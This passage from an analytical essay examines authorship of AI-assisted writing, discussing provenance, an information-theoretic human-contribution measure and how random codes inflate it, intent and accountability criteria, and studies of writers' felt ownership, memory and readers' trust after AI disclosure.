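The provenance criterion has a further difficulty, because the model's contribution itself draws on other people's writing. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Provenance Problem*, imagine researchers who give a model fragments of an argument, get back a lucid paragraph, and think it says what they had been trying to say. Unknown to them, the paragraph closely follows an obscure 1975 paper that they have never read. The model learned from that paper in training but can't identify it as the source.

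If the researchers disclose that they used AI, they no longer take credit for an idea they did not have, but the scholar who had it in 1975 still gets none. Earp and colleagues admit that the case is uncertain, since one obscure paper has little influence on a model and the match might be a coincidence. They also point out that something similar happens when a senior colleague passes on an idea from a paper they read decades ago and have forgotten. The physics blog 4gravitons' *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025) replies that academia gives priority to whoever published an idea first, and has never assigned credit by tracing how the idea reached later writers.

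Writers are also unreliable at remembering what they contributed. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) cites research in which people later misremembered whether ideas and text had come from them or from AI, especially when they had mixed the two. A record of the process only partly helps. In a study of image editing, *Who Shaped What?* (2026) found that people who reviewed their edit history sometimes remembered forgotten choices without changing their view of who had contributed what. Some of the disagreement was about what their actions amounted to, and an edit log doesn't record that.

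### Measuring contribution with information theory

If memory and intuition are unreliable, a number would be welcome. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose one based on how predictable a text is. Their idea is that if a person's input makes the finished text much easier for a language model to predict, the person must have supplied much of the information in it. The measure is

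φ = I(x; y) / I(y), where I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y | x)

and the symbols have these meanings:

- x is what the person gave the model, such as a prompt, notes or a draft.
- y is the text that the model returned.
- I(y) = −log p(y) is the *surprisal* of the text, where p(y) is the probability that the model would generate exactly y without the person's input. The less likely the text, the higher its surprisal.
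- I(y | x) = −log p(y | x) is the surprisal that remains when the model has x.
- I(x; y) is the surprisal that the person's input removed.
- φ (phi) is the human contribution, usually between 0 and 1.

A model generates text in pieces called tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the tokens' surprisals, which are the negative logarithms of those probabilities, add up to the surprisal of the text. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

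In this example, each word of the text "Buses run at night" is one token. The table gives invented probabilities for each word when the model has no prompt, when the prompt is only the topic "transport", and when the prompt contains a student's notes on night services.

| Word | No prompt | Topic only | Student's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 1/1,024 (10 bits) | 1/64 (6 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
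| run | 1/64 (6 bits) | 1/32 (5 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| at | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| night | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| Whole text | 24 bits | 18 bits | 6 bits |

The topic alone removes 6 of the 24 bits, so φ = 6/24 = 0.25. The notes remove 18, so φ = 18/24 = 0.75. The student who wrote notes gets three times the credit of the student who typed only a topic, which seems about right.

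Xie and colleagues tested the measure on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents, 2,000 of each. They had models polish a complete text, expand a summary, or write from a title or a bare subject, and the scores generally decreased in that order. Three annotators then compared 1,500 pairs of cases and judged which had more human contribution. Their judgements matched the measure 95.93% of the time. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

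Under this measure, the columnist gets no credit for selecting among the model's sixty arguments, because the choice came after the model generated them and so is not part of x. Counting the choice would add little, since a choice among sixty options carries at most log₂ 60 ≈ 6 bits, compared with perhaps a thousand for a whole column. Xie and colleagues warn that selecting and editing AI output may be a significant creative input, and that informational contribution is not the same as creativity or originality.

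### How random codes earned human credit

In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (October 2026), Amin, Lu and Yin showed that the measure can be much more wrong than that warning suggests. They added a few random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11, to a prompt and asked the model to copy them into its article. The codes are unrelated to the news story, so whoever supplies them contributes nothing to its substance.

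The researchers used 300 news items and seven models, from Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to GLM-5.2, with 753 billion. Each model wrote articles and scored its own output. On a subset of 30 items, Llama-3.1-8B's scores followed the expected order: 0.85 for polishing a full article, 0.71 for expanding a summary, 0.54 for a title and 0.49 for a subject. Across all 300 items, its articles written from a title averaged 0.55, or 0.75 when the prompt also contained eight random codes. A title with random codes therefore scored higher than a summary of the article's key ideas had scored on the subset.

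Asking for the codes might have changed the articles in other ways. To rule that out, Amin and colleagues attached eight codes to finished articles and scored the same text under different prompts. When the evaluating model saw a prompt with the matching codes, the average score was 32 to 51 points out of 100 higher than with a prompt without codes, depending on the model. All 2,100 articles scored higher. Different codes in the same format produced part of this gain, but the matching codes still led to scores 16 to 29 points higher. Three of the models gave similar results on 200 scientific abstracts.

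The result also depends on how much of the prompt the evaluator has. Articles that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with the codes included averaged 85% human when the evaluator had the full prompt, and 15% when it had only the request without the codes. An AI company with complete logs and a teacher with an incomplete copy of the prompt could reach opposite conclusions about the same page.

The bus example shows why this happens. Suppose the person who typed only the topic also asks for a random code at the end of the text. The code carries, say, 48 bits without the prompt and practically none with it. The whole text now carries 24 + 48 = 72 bits without the prompt and 18 with it, so φ = (72 − 18)/72 = 0.75. The topic and the code together now score as much as the student's notes did. Amin and colleagues prove that φ is always an average of the scores of a text's parts, weighted by each part's share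 of the surprisal. Random strings are very surprising and easy to copy, so they get a lot of weight and a score near 1. A decisive step in an argument may be predictable once someone has made it, in which case it gets little weight.

Few people are likely to cheat this way, since any editor would notice random codes in a news story. Subtler tricks had little effect. Making the model include two rare words, for example, raised the score by only about 3 points. Adding codes didn't raise the score of a full human draft at all, because it was already about as high as codes could make it. In a laboratory protocol, an exact code might even be the contribution. But ordinary prompts are full of names, quotations and figures that a model can't guess but can easily copy, and under this measure the person gets credit for them whether or not they matter to the text.

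Kim and colleagues measure ideas more directly. Their system, CoTrace, uses a language model to break a conversation into goals and specific requirements, then label who introduced each one or prompted the other party to introduce it. In 638 real conversations, AI models contributed only 11 to 26% of the shaping of goals, but their share grew as the goals became more specific. Ten people who saw such analyses of their own conversations changed their ratings of who had contributed what by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. CoTrace's measure is closer to what a teacher wants to know, and random codes should affect it less.

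An estimate of someone's contribution based only on a transcript is limited to what the conversation contains. Suppose the record contains a detailed prompt and a finished article. If the person wrote the prompt, their contribution was, say, 0.8. If they pasted it from an earlier chat with another model, their contribution was 0. An evaluator with only this record must give the same answer in both cases. An answer of 0.4 is wrong by 0.4 either way, and any other answer has a larger error in one of the cases. Amin and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, every method that relies on the transcript alone is off by at least half the contribution in question. Such methods may be accurate on average where most people write their own prompts, but establishing what one person did requires evidence of what happened before the prompt.

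### What depends on the purpose of the text

Who contributed what settles authorship in the extreme cases. On any of these views, a writer who had AI fix the spelling supplied nearly everything, and someone who typed one line and accepted the AI's output supplied almost nothing. Between these extremes, contributions can be used to settle a narrower question, such as who organised the argument, once the relying party has decided what to ask.

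Knowing who contributed what doesn't settle which question about authorship to ask. People read an editor's letter mainly to learn what the editor thinks, and by that standard Ewalt wrote his own letter. If he entered the same letter for an essay prize, the judges would have good reason to object, even though he had produced it in the same way.

Different people often rely on the same text for different things. Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, argues in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that a journal's job is to certify that a paper is competent and original, and that reviewers have never needed to know who wrote its sentences. Double-anonymised review even hides the authors' names from them. He would leave questions of credit to funders and to hiring and promotion committees.

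This is sensible for readers who want to know whether an argument is sound. It is less helpful to the committees, which see a name on a published paper and are usually less able than the editor to find out what that person did. Schuklenk replies that editors can't find out either, because detectors are unreliable and nobody can verify what authors report about themselves. He thinks journals should instead require a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches for the claims and sources and accepts the professional consequences if they are false, however the text was produced.

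## Can authorship be settled by who meant the text and who answers for it?

Schuklenk wants journals to have a guarantor and to stop worrying about who the author is, but many people think taking responsibility for a text is what makes someone its author. Ted Sorensen took this view when he called Kennedy the author of speeches Sorensen had drafted.

Under the *intent criterion*, the author is whoever meant what the text says. Under the *accountability criterion*, the author is whoever is able and obliged to explain, defend and correct the text, and bears the consequences if it is wrong. Under either criterion, a person can be the author of ideas and sentences that came from a machine, which the provenance criterion rules out.

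### Meaning a text and meaning to mislead

People arguing about intent often conflate whether the writer meant what the text says with whether the writer meant to mislead anyone about how they produced it.

Suppose a columnist asks an AI about congestion charges and gets an argument they had never considered. They think about it for a week, try to refute it, come to believe it, and publish it under their own name. They mean every sentence, but whether they also mean to mislead depends on what they expect readers to assume. They are trying to deceive readers if they keep quiet about the AI to get credit for an original idea, but not if they think readers care only about whether the argument is good.

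Now suppose a student works out an argument alone, writes the essay, and has an AI polish the sentences, although the course bans AI. This student also means what the essay says, and the argument is their own whether or not they intend to mislead the teacher. They do intend to if they sign a statement that they used no AI. A student who never read the ban has still broken it, but without intending to mislead the teacher.

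Intent to deceive matters when judging whether someone behaved badly, but it is a poor test of authorship. People can lie about how they produced a text that is plainly theirs, while a student who hands in an essay with a note explaining that ChatGPT wrote it is being honest about a text that isn't. Readers may also form false beliefs that nobody meant to give them, such as the assumption, described in *Writing is thinking*, that the writer reasoned through every step.

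A more promising test is whether the writer means what the text says. In *Authorship and ChatGPT* (2024), van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker define an author as someone who engages in "normal writing". Normal writers intend to write, know what they are writing about, and use their own words. They usually also address a reader they hope to inform, amuse or otherwise affect. ChatGPT isn't an author under this definition, because van Woudenberg and colleagues think it intends nothing and doesn't know what it is writing.

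It is harder to say what a person must do to mean a text that software wrote. Hurshman and colleagues consider the objection that such a text has no author because no intention guided the choice of words. The objection draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that communicating involves intending other people to understand you and to recognise that intention. Hurshman and colleagues reply that the user can supply the missing intention. In their example, Professor Jones directs a language model as a senior scientist directs a postdoc, reviews the draft, and endorses it as an expression of what she wants to say.

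But a person means only as much of an AI text as they have understood, and they can assent to more than that. Someone who skims a page and clicks "accept" has, in a sense, assented to sentences they never took in. Kato, whose AI-polished papers were sometimes more readable but less well argued, could easily have approved a version that no longer made the intended argument. A student who wrote that "some people" would leave the car at home, and who doesn't notice that the AI changed it to "many people", has approved a claim they didn't mean.

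Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, reconstructs the idea of authorship behind copyright law and arrives at a stricter condition, that an author's intentions must help to explain why the work turned out as it did. For *Red Wall*, the artist Andy Goldsworthy covered an indoor wall with wet, clay-rich earth, which cracked as it dried. He did not draw the cracks, but he chose the earth, the water and the room, and he can explain those choices. The same pattern in a dry lakebed has no author. Professor Jones seems to meet this condition, because she set the thesis and the structure before the model wrote anything. The columnist's agreement came later, so it explains why the argument is in the newspaper but not why it took the form it did.

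### Signing words that nobody meant

Van Woudenberg and colleagues are more willing to count someone who adopts a text after the fact as its author. If you saw a snail crawl over a beach and leave a trail that read "I love you", you wouldn't take it as a declaration of love unless your partner then wrote "Really! —Elizabeth" underneath. Similarly, a printed gift card that reads "You're awesome!" encourages nobody until a friend signs it. Following the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, they treat such adoption as a real form of authorship. They hold that a text from ChatGPT starts with no author and can acquire one when somebody makes it their own.

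They also describe a student, Alice, who hands in a paper that ChatGPT produced. The teacher doesn't know this, gives it an A+, and feels that she has learned something important. If Elizabeth can become the author of a snail's trail by signing it, Alice should be able to become the author of ChatGPT's paper by putting her name at the top. Yet van Woudenberg and colleagues think the teacher would have good reason to be annoyed, because the paper isn't Alice's own work.

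Both judgements seem right, and they differ because the readers want to know different things. Elizabeth's partner wants to know whether Elizabeth loves them, and her signature is good evidence of that wherever the words came from. Alice's teacher wants to know whether Alice can construct an argument, and her signature is no evidence of that, even if she believes every word she signed. Adopting a text can make it express what someone thinks without making it evidence of an ability they never used.

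### The argument that AI cannot be an author

The accountability criterion is best known from an argument about AI systems, which many scientific journals use to keep chatbots off their lists of authors:

1. An author must be able to take responsibility for the text.
2. An AI system cannot take responsibility for anything.
3. Therefore, an AI system cannot be an author.

Van Woudenberg and colleagues support the first premise by listing uses of an author's name that a chatbot's name cannot serve. People use an author's name to track the quality of someone's work, to find out who owes them an explanation, and to judge what praise or blame that person deserves. The name also helps them decide how seriously to take a text, since a declaration of war means more from a president than from a small niece. It also identifies who should receive royalties or pay for any damage.

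The second premise relies on the philosopher William Alston's account of assertion. To assert something is partly to take responsibility for its truth, which means laying yourself open to reproach if it is false. ChatGPT has more than once generated the sentence "The capital of The Netherlands is Rotterdam." Under Alston's account, it did not assert this, because it can't lay itself open to reproach. It can't make promises either, for the same reason.

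Some of their other evidence is dated, such as the observation that ChatGPT had no senses, since current systems can process images and sound, and look things up. But the argument from responsibility doesn't depend on how accurate or well informed a system is. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, apply it to agents that can plan a study, analyse the data and write the paper with little supervision. They distinguish between causing something and being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage, but people hold the parent responsible. Resnik and colleagues think today's agents resemble the child in this respect, because they lack moral understanding and motivation. They acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower bar for moral responsibility, and leave open whether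 a future system could qualify.

One objection is that people say things like "You weren't the author of that essay, ChatGPT was", and these statements seem true. Van Woudenberg and colleagues reply that the speaker means only that ChatGPT *produced* the essay, much as someone might say that an automatic door "knew" they were there.

A more serious worry is that the argument settles the question by definition. *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (2023) accepts the argument but concedes that it may seem to do so "by sheer stipulation". AI might one day write as well as people do and still not count as an author, because the editors reserve the word for members of the moral community. The best defence is that readers need someone to go to when a text is wrong. That is a good reason to put an accountable person's name on every text, but a weaker reason to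 call that person the author, since "guarantor" would do just as well.

### Why the person who signs may not be an author either

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the AI isn't an author, not that the person who signs is one. The argument makes accountability necessary for authorship, but showing that the signer is an author would require accountability to be sufficient too. There are many counterexamples to that. The parent in the gift shop has to answer for the plate without having broken it. Van Woudenberg and colleagues compare OpenAI to a parent who apologises for a child's rude remark, since the company may bear some responsibility for what ChatGPT generates without being its author.

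The philosopher Robert Pennock, one of Resnik's co-authors, comes closest to treating accountability as sufficient for authorship. In an essay for American Scientist (2024), he argues that authorship in science is less about authoring a text than about *authorising* it. Scientists who sign a paper endorse it as they would a cheque, confirming that they have checked the protocols, data, calculations and results, and will stand by them. He treats AI as one more tool whose faults scientists have to catch. Pennock's own team once got corrupted results because of an obscure incompatibility between the Mac and PC versions of Excel, and it was the team's job to find the error.

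This account suits scientific papers, because their readers mostly want to know whether they can trust the evidence. Pennock contrasts such papers with novels, where the writing is the point. But the comparison with a cheque doesn't establish who wrote the text. People usually endorse cheques that somebody else wrote, and an endorsement can make them liable without making them the writer. Pennock would rather replace the word "author" with a list of who did what, like film credits, an idea he first proposed in 1996. AI would be listed as equipment.

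Resnik and colleagues discuss a case in which a scientist assigns a project to an AI agent, comes back two weeks later to a finished draft, makes some revisions and approves it. Under current rules, the paper may have no eligible author, because the agent can't answer for it and the scientist hasn't contributed enough. They reject naming the agent as an author. They would require the scientist to do more from the beginning or, failing that, to add something useful at the end, such as auditing the data or reproducing an experiment. This advice is sensible, but it implies that a person can be fully prepared to answer for a paper without being its author.

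### Whether every author must answer for everything

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, attacks the first premise of the argument against AI authors. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. If authors must take responsibility for a paper as a whole, each of them must be able to answer for all of it.
2. In large scientific collaborations, many of the people listed as authors can't do this. An expert in data analysis may barely understand the hypothesis, and sometimes not even the lead author can vouch for every part.
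3. Therefore, either authorship doesn't require responsibility for the whole paper, or science has far fewer authors than its papers list.

These collaborations can be enormous. Hurshman and colleagues mention a 2021 paper on Covid vaccination with more than 15,000 co-authors.

Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop responsibility as a requirement for authorship, in which case some AI systems may already deserve to be authors. They could enforce it strictly, which would disqualify a great many scientists and leave some important papers with no author. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. Levy thinks this last option would disturb current practice least, and it would still exclude AI, which can't answer even for its own part.

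A defender of the existing rules might say that authors don't need to know the answers themselves, as long as they make sure that someone investigates any problem. Levy finds this too weak, because a research coordinator who had nothing to do with the study could do the same. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (2026) avoids this problem by combining the two duties. Every author answers for their own part, and at least some of them make sure that questions about any part get resolved, so the statistician now qualifies and the coordinator doesn't.

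Resnik and colleagues reply to Levy, less convincingly, that someone must be responsible if the data turn out to be flawed or the images fabricated. That shows every paper needs an accountable person, but not that every author must be one. Still, Levy's argument counts mainly against making each author responsible for the whole paper. It does little to weaken the more modest requirement that authors answer for what they did.

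### What the senior scientist and the AI user must each answer for

The modest requirement causes problems when one person works with an AI. Hurshman and colleagues count Professor Jones, who works with an AI, as an author because she contributes the same things as Professor Smith, whose draft came from a postdoc.

The strongest reply is that the two professors may still have different duties. Smith's postdoc can answer for the draft, so Smith can reasonably trust him with some of the details. The model can't, so nobody answers for its part of the work unless Jones does. Hurshman and colleagues largely accept this. They think Jones probably has to check the draft more critically than Smith does, and they deny authorship to users who don't review the text properly. The argument still works if Jones is careful, but she is then no longer doing exactly what Smith does.

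Hurshman and colleagues add that a Jones who does all this may in some sense be *more* of an author than Smith. This is plausible if authorship means being able to answer for the paper, since Jones can vouch for all of it and Smith perhaps can't. It is much less plausible as a claim about who thought of the arguments, because checking a draft more carefully doesn't mean Jones thought of more of them.

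They add that even if Jones is an author, her university could reasonably discourage her from working this way, because the postdocs she no longer employs lose mentoring and jobs.

### Full blame and little credit

A person who writes with AI may also deserve much less credit when the text is good, but as much blame as ever when it is bad. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, starting from the conditions people ordinarily attach to credit and blame. A person can deserve blame for a bad result merely by being careless, however little work they did, but to deserve credit for a good one they must have put in some effort, shown some talent or made some sacrifice. AI can take most of the effort and talent out of writing, but the user still has a duty to check the text.

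Suppose the city official types one line asking for a briefing on who should be exempt from the congestion charge, skims the result and signs it. The briefing is clear, well organised and persuasive. It also says the night buses run until three in the morning, but they stop at midnight. The head of the department relies on this and cancels the exemption for night workers, who now have no bus home and must pay to drive. The official could have checked the timetable in two minutes, so they deserve full blame for the error, even though software wrote the sentence. But they deserve hardly any credit for the clear prose, since they used no skill in producing it.

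If the official had spent two days checking and correcting the briefing, they would deserve credit for that work and less blame for any error that remained. How far the blame exceeds the credit depends on what the person did with the AI's text.

Government ministers already take the blame for their civil servants' mistakes without deserving much credit for the prose those civil servants write. The civil servants deserve the rest of the credit, but when an AI writes the prose, perhaps nobody does. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call this an "achievement gap". They expect such gaps to become common as people stop producing good work themselves and start supervising the systems that produce it.

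The asymmetry makes accountability a poor guide to credit. The official's signature is almost no evidence of whether the official can write. *Owning what one did not make* (2026) suggests that when a title is wrong for a person, a humbler one may be right. The same work may give someone a sound claim to be a text's editor but not its sole creator. The official could honestly put "approved by" in front of their name after checking the briefing. A similar label would not help Alice, because her teacher asked for a paper that Alice wrote.

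### Five hard cases

The table applies the four criteria to the person who signs each text. It treats the argument as the most important part of the text, and "intent" here means only that the signer meant what the text says.

| Case | Contribution | Provenance | Intent | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A columnist comes to believe an AI's argument and puts it in their own words | Partly: the choice and the wording | No | Yes | Yes |
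| A student has AI polish their own essay, against the rules of the course | Yes | Yes, apart from some wording | Yes | Yes |
| Professor Jones gives a model her thesis and a rough structure, then checks its draft | Yes | Partly: the thesis and structure | Yes | Yes |
| A scientist gives an AI agent a topic, then studies and approves its finished paper | Very little | No | Yes, by the time they approve it | Yes, if they can defend the analysis |
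| An official signs an AI briefing after skimming it | Very little | No | Not for the parts they missed | Partly: they owe answers they may not have |

The four tests give the most conflicting results for the scientist, who means what the paper says and can answer for it but supplied almost none of it. The student is the only person in the table who clearly passes all four, and also the only one who has broken a rule.

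## Do writers and readers see the line in the same place?

A student who takes an argument from an AI and writes it up in their own words may sincerely feel like its author. The teacher who marks the essay didn't see it being written and has to judge from the text or from what the student admits. Researchers have run experiments on both writers and readers.

### How much a text feels like the writer's own

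In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) gave 302 native English speakers half an hour to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words. Participants could use GPT-4.1 as much as they liked in a panel beside their draft. Before each new request, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone. At the end, they rated how much they felt like the essay's author and how much they had controlled the writing.

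Confidence fell by an average of 0.115 points with each exchange, while trust in the AI rose by about as much. Confidence held fairly steady for 171 people, ended at least two points lower for 83, and dropped but recovered for 33. The three groups had started out equally confident. Those whose confidence ended lower felt much less like authors than the steady group, and those who recovered were in between. Those who ended lower also made more requests for direct edits than the steady group, while those who recovered asked for feedback more often than those who didn't.

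Park and colleagues then measured how much of the AI's material ended up in each essay, by counting shared three-word sequences and scoring similarity of meaning. By both measures, the people who lost confidence had used more of it than the steady group. But the groups differed much more in how much they felt like the author of their essay. A standard conversion of the published test statistics suggests that the grouping accounts for about 20% of the variation in felt authorship and only about 4% of the variation in use of the AI's text.

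Part of that gap may come from the word-sequence measure, which captures the share of the AI's text that ended up in the essay rather than the share of the essay that came from the AI. Someone who requests one draft and pastes it in scores high, while someone who requests five different drafts and pastes in one scores much lower, although the AI wrote both essays. The experiment also can't show whether losing confidence leads people to rely on the AI or relying on it reduces their confidence. Everyone had the AI, so there was no unaided group to compare them with.

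*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) compared unaided writing with AI-assisted writing. 176 people with university degrees wrote an email alone, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a style coach. The AI, GPT-4o, offered at most one sentence at a time, and only on request. After each task, participants answered four questions about how much the text felt like theirs, including whether they felt responsible for it. On a 7-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter, although only about 30% of the words in those texts came from the AI. Participants found the assisted tasks less demanding, and the quality of the writing was about the same or slightly lower.

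Participants wrote the email without AI and the cover letter with it, so the kind of text may explain some of the drop. Another part of the experiment avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues randomly chose half the participants to get suggestions in their own style, based on a sample of their earlier writing. These participants felt more ownership, by 0.43 points, and also took more text from the AI, by about 5 percentage points.

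The feeling of ownership therefore rose along with the AI's share of the text. A sentence can sound like you even if you didn't do the work of writing it. One could still defend the feeling, since a sentence that sounds like you may be closer to what you wanted to say. Supplying the sample may also have strengthened the feeling, because people tend to feel more ownership when they contribute more. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshi and Vogel in which writing longer prompts partly restored the feeling.

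### Signing a postcard that an AI wrote

In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 2023) asked 30 people to produce postcards to a friend from an imaginary trip to New York. Each person wrote one card alone. GPT-3 wrote the others, and participants edited up to 30 words, chose one of three versions, or took the only version offered. They mostly felt that the AI cards belonged to the AI, and being able to edit up to 30 words made no detectable difference.

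They then posted the cards on a website that had a box for the author's name. For each way of using the AI, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI, and most of the others gave just their own name. Seventeen thought that labelling AI text should not be compulsory, and one worried that readers "would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered".

A second experiment, with 96 people, suggests that this reluctance isn't limited to AI. Participants again received AI-written cards, but were told that a human ghostwriter had written one of them. When they thought the ghostwriter was human, they were more inclined to see the card as the ghostwriter's, and the mismatch between whose text it felt like and whose name they put on it was larger.

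A postcard is easy to sign, though, because the friend who receives it looks at the name to see who is thinking of them and hardly cares who composed the sentences. People who sign an AI-written postcard might well hesitate to sign an AI-written research report.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar loss of ownership with a newer model, which supports the first half of the finding. Neither they nor Park and colleagues asked anyone to name an author, so the evidence for the second half still comes mainly from the postcards. The studies had conflicting results on personal style. Draxler and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the writing of half their first group and falsely told the other half they had done the same. They found no difference in ownership, but with 30 people they could easily have missed a modest effect. Or believing a text is in your style may matter more than whether it is.

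### Remembering who had the idea

Feelings of ownership may also depend on memory, and people don't reliably remember whether an idea was their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of short solutions to problems such as plastic in the oceans, then write a sentence about each. Participants came up with some of the ideas and wrote some of the sentences alone, and had to copy the rest from a chatbot. A week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether each idea had been their own or had come with AI support. The table shows how often they said the idea was their own, counting only sentences they remembered working on.

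| | They wrote the sentence | The AI wrote the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The idea was theirs | 92% | 64% |
| The idea was the AI's | 62% | 21% |

People apparently used who had written a sentence as a clue to where its idea had come from. They claimed the AI's idea as their own three times as often when they had written the sentence themselves as when the AI had written it. If asked a week later, the student who put an assistant's six points into 100 new words could likewise tell the teacher in good faith that the argument was their own.

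The participants also overestimated by 12% how well they had identified the source of ideas. This was a hard memory test, with 40 ideas of about three words each, and people probably remember the origin of a dissertation's main argument better. But some writers have to declare their AI use months after finishing a draft.

### Credit for the same contribution

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) compared how people credit AI and human partners. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that knowledge workers consistently gave an AI less credit than a human for equivalent contributions to a piece of writing, but still thought it important to disclose its involvement. The credit also depended on the type and amount of the AI's contribution and on how much initiative it took, according to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026).

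People who judge this way would give Professor Jones's AI model less credit than Professor Smith's postdoc for the same draft. The difference is partly reasonable, because a postdoc needs credit to get a job and a model doesn't, but readers still need to know who wrote what.

Self-interest can also affect these judgements. Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe a study of AI-generated art in which 432 laypeople rated their own creations more favourably than other people's, especially when money was at stake.

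### What professional writers would hand over

Google DeepMind's app Fabula plans a story scene by scene and drafts the script. For *Fabula* (2026), Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues interviewed 42 experts about the app or watched them use it. Most worked in or taught theatre, film or television. They disagreed about who authored the results. Some felt a script was theirs because they had edited it extensively, while others felt it lacked an authorial voice or pointed out that the AI had written most of it. One worried that people with similar prompts would get similar stories, and asked "is that my story or is that the other thousand people".

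The writers agreed more about which jobs to give the AI. Many liked it for early ideas, building a fictional world, or criticising a script they had already written. Several would then have left the app and written the dialogue themselves. One screenwriter called pasting in AI dialogue without rewriting it "the most pessimistic" way to use AI.

These writers would accept an AI's ideas more readily than its words, whereas a philosophy teacher would probably rather a student took wording from an AI than ideas. Playwrights often find a premise easily, and much of their skill is in writing dialogue. Another screenwriter objected to becoming "just a sort of arbiter of what is good or bad", which is roughly what the columnist with sixty arguments had become.

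The people who built Fabula also ran the study and recruited writers through their own networks, so the writers most hostile to AI are probably missing. The results are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

### What readers prefer when nobody tells them

Chakrabarty and Dhillon tested whether readers prefer human writing when they don't know whether a person or an AI wrote it. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. They gave three language models the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages from each author. They also trained GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and had it write passages.

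The 28 writers and 131 lay readers then judged pairs of passages. No writer judged a pair that included their own passage. The table shows how often most judges chose the AI's passage.

| Judges and question | Models given 20 samples | Model trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: which is better written? | 17% | 62% |
| Lay readers: which is better written? | 56% | 69% |
| Experts: which is closer to the author's style? | 28% | 81% |
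| Lay readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 47% | 80% |

The experts strongly preferred human writing until the model was trained on the author's books. Lay readers leaned towards the AI's writing (56%) even before that training, but they agreed with one another so little that the figure is weak evidence of a preference. They tended to praise passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them.

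The trained model beat writers imitating an author, not the author, and it had learned from hundreds of times more text than those writers had in front of them. A 450-word passage also can't show whether a writer can keep a whole novel coherent.

When 21 of the writers learned where the passages they had chosen came from, one was "pretty horrified", and many began to doubt their own taste. Some decided that what mattered about writing was the process and intention behind it. Learning the source changed their minds, since they had liked the words well enough before they knew it.

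### What honesty costs

Learning that a writer used AI also changes how readers see the writer. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with several thousand participants, covering tasks from routine communication to art. People consistently trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, apparently because they saw the AI use as less legitimate. Trust fell however the disclosure was worded, and even when it was mandatory. It fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

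Other experiments separate opinions of the text from opinions of its writer. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people preferred AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, but liked them less once they knew. In Rae's experiment, labelling a text's creator as an AI user didn't change how much readers trusted the text's quality, but it made them think the creator was less qualified and less hard-working.

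A teacher can reasonably lower their estimate of a student's ability after learning that AI wrote the essay, but it is harder to justify trusting an official less because AI tidied a memo that the official had carefully checked. Readers can't tell these cases apart if they learn only that someone "used AI", which covers both fixing the spelling and having AI write the text from a one-line prompt. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) notes that few researchers have systematically tested how readers respond to different degrees of AI involvement, so it is unclear how much a writer gains by explaining that the help was minor.

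A writer who doesn't disclose AI use loses no trust if nobody finds out. If somebody else reveals it, the writer loses more trust than by admitting it, as Schilke and Reimann found in their later experiments. Suppose a writer loses twice as much trust through exposure as through disclosure. A writer who cares only about being trusted is then better off staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. Readers are increasingly unable to recognise AI text unaided, so the chance may often be well below that. Journals that require disclosure are therefore asking authors to accept a loss of trust that a dishonest colleague can usually avoid.

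Undisclosed AI use can also harm writers who didn't use AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites evidence that readers penalise text they suspect is AI-generated in settings they believe contain both AI and human writing. Without reliable labels, they may suspect any book, including one a person wrote alone. Writing for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI use becomes more common.

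### Why feeling like the author is a poor test

A writer's feeling that a text isn't really theirs is worth taking seriously. In the essay experiment, the people who felt least like authors had, on average, used more of the AI's text. But feeling like the author is much weaker evidence that someone did the work, because people can also feel that way when an AI imitates their style, or when they write up an AI's idea and forget where it came from.

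A writer's feeling of ownership also doesn't show a reader who will take responsibility for a memo, or whether a student can build an argument. If a mark or a job depended on how much ownership people reported, they would have a reason to report more. Writers who want to disclose AI use accurately would do better to note what came from the AI as they work.

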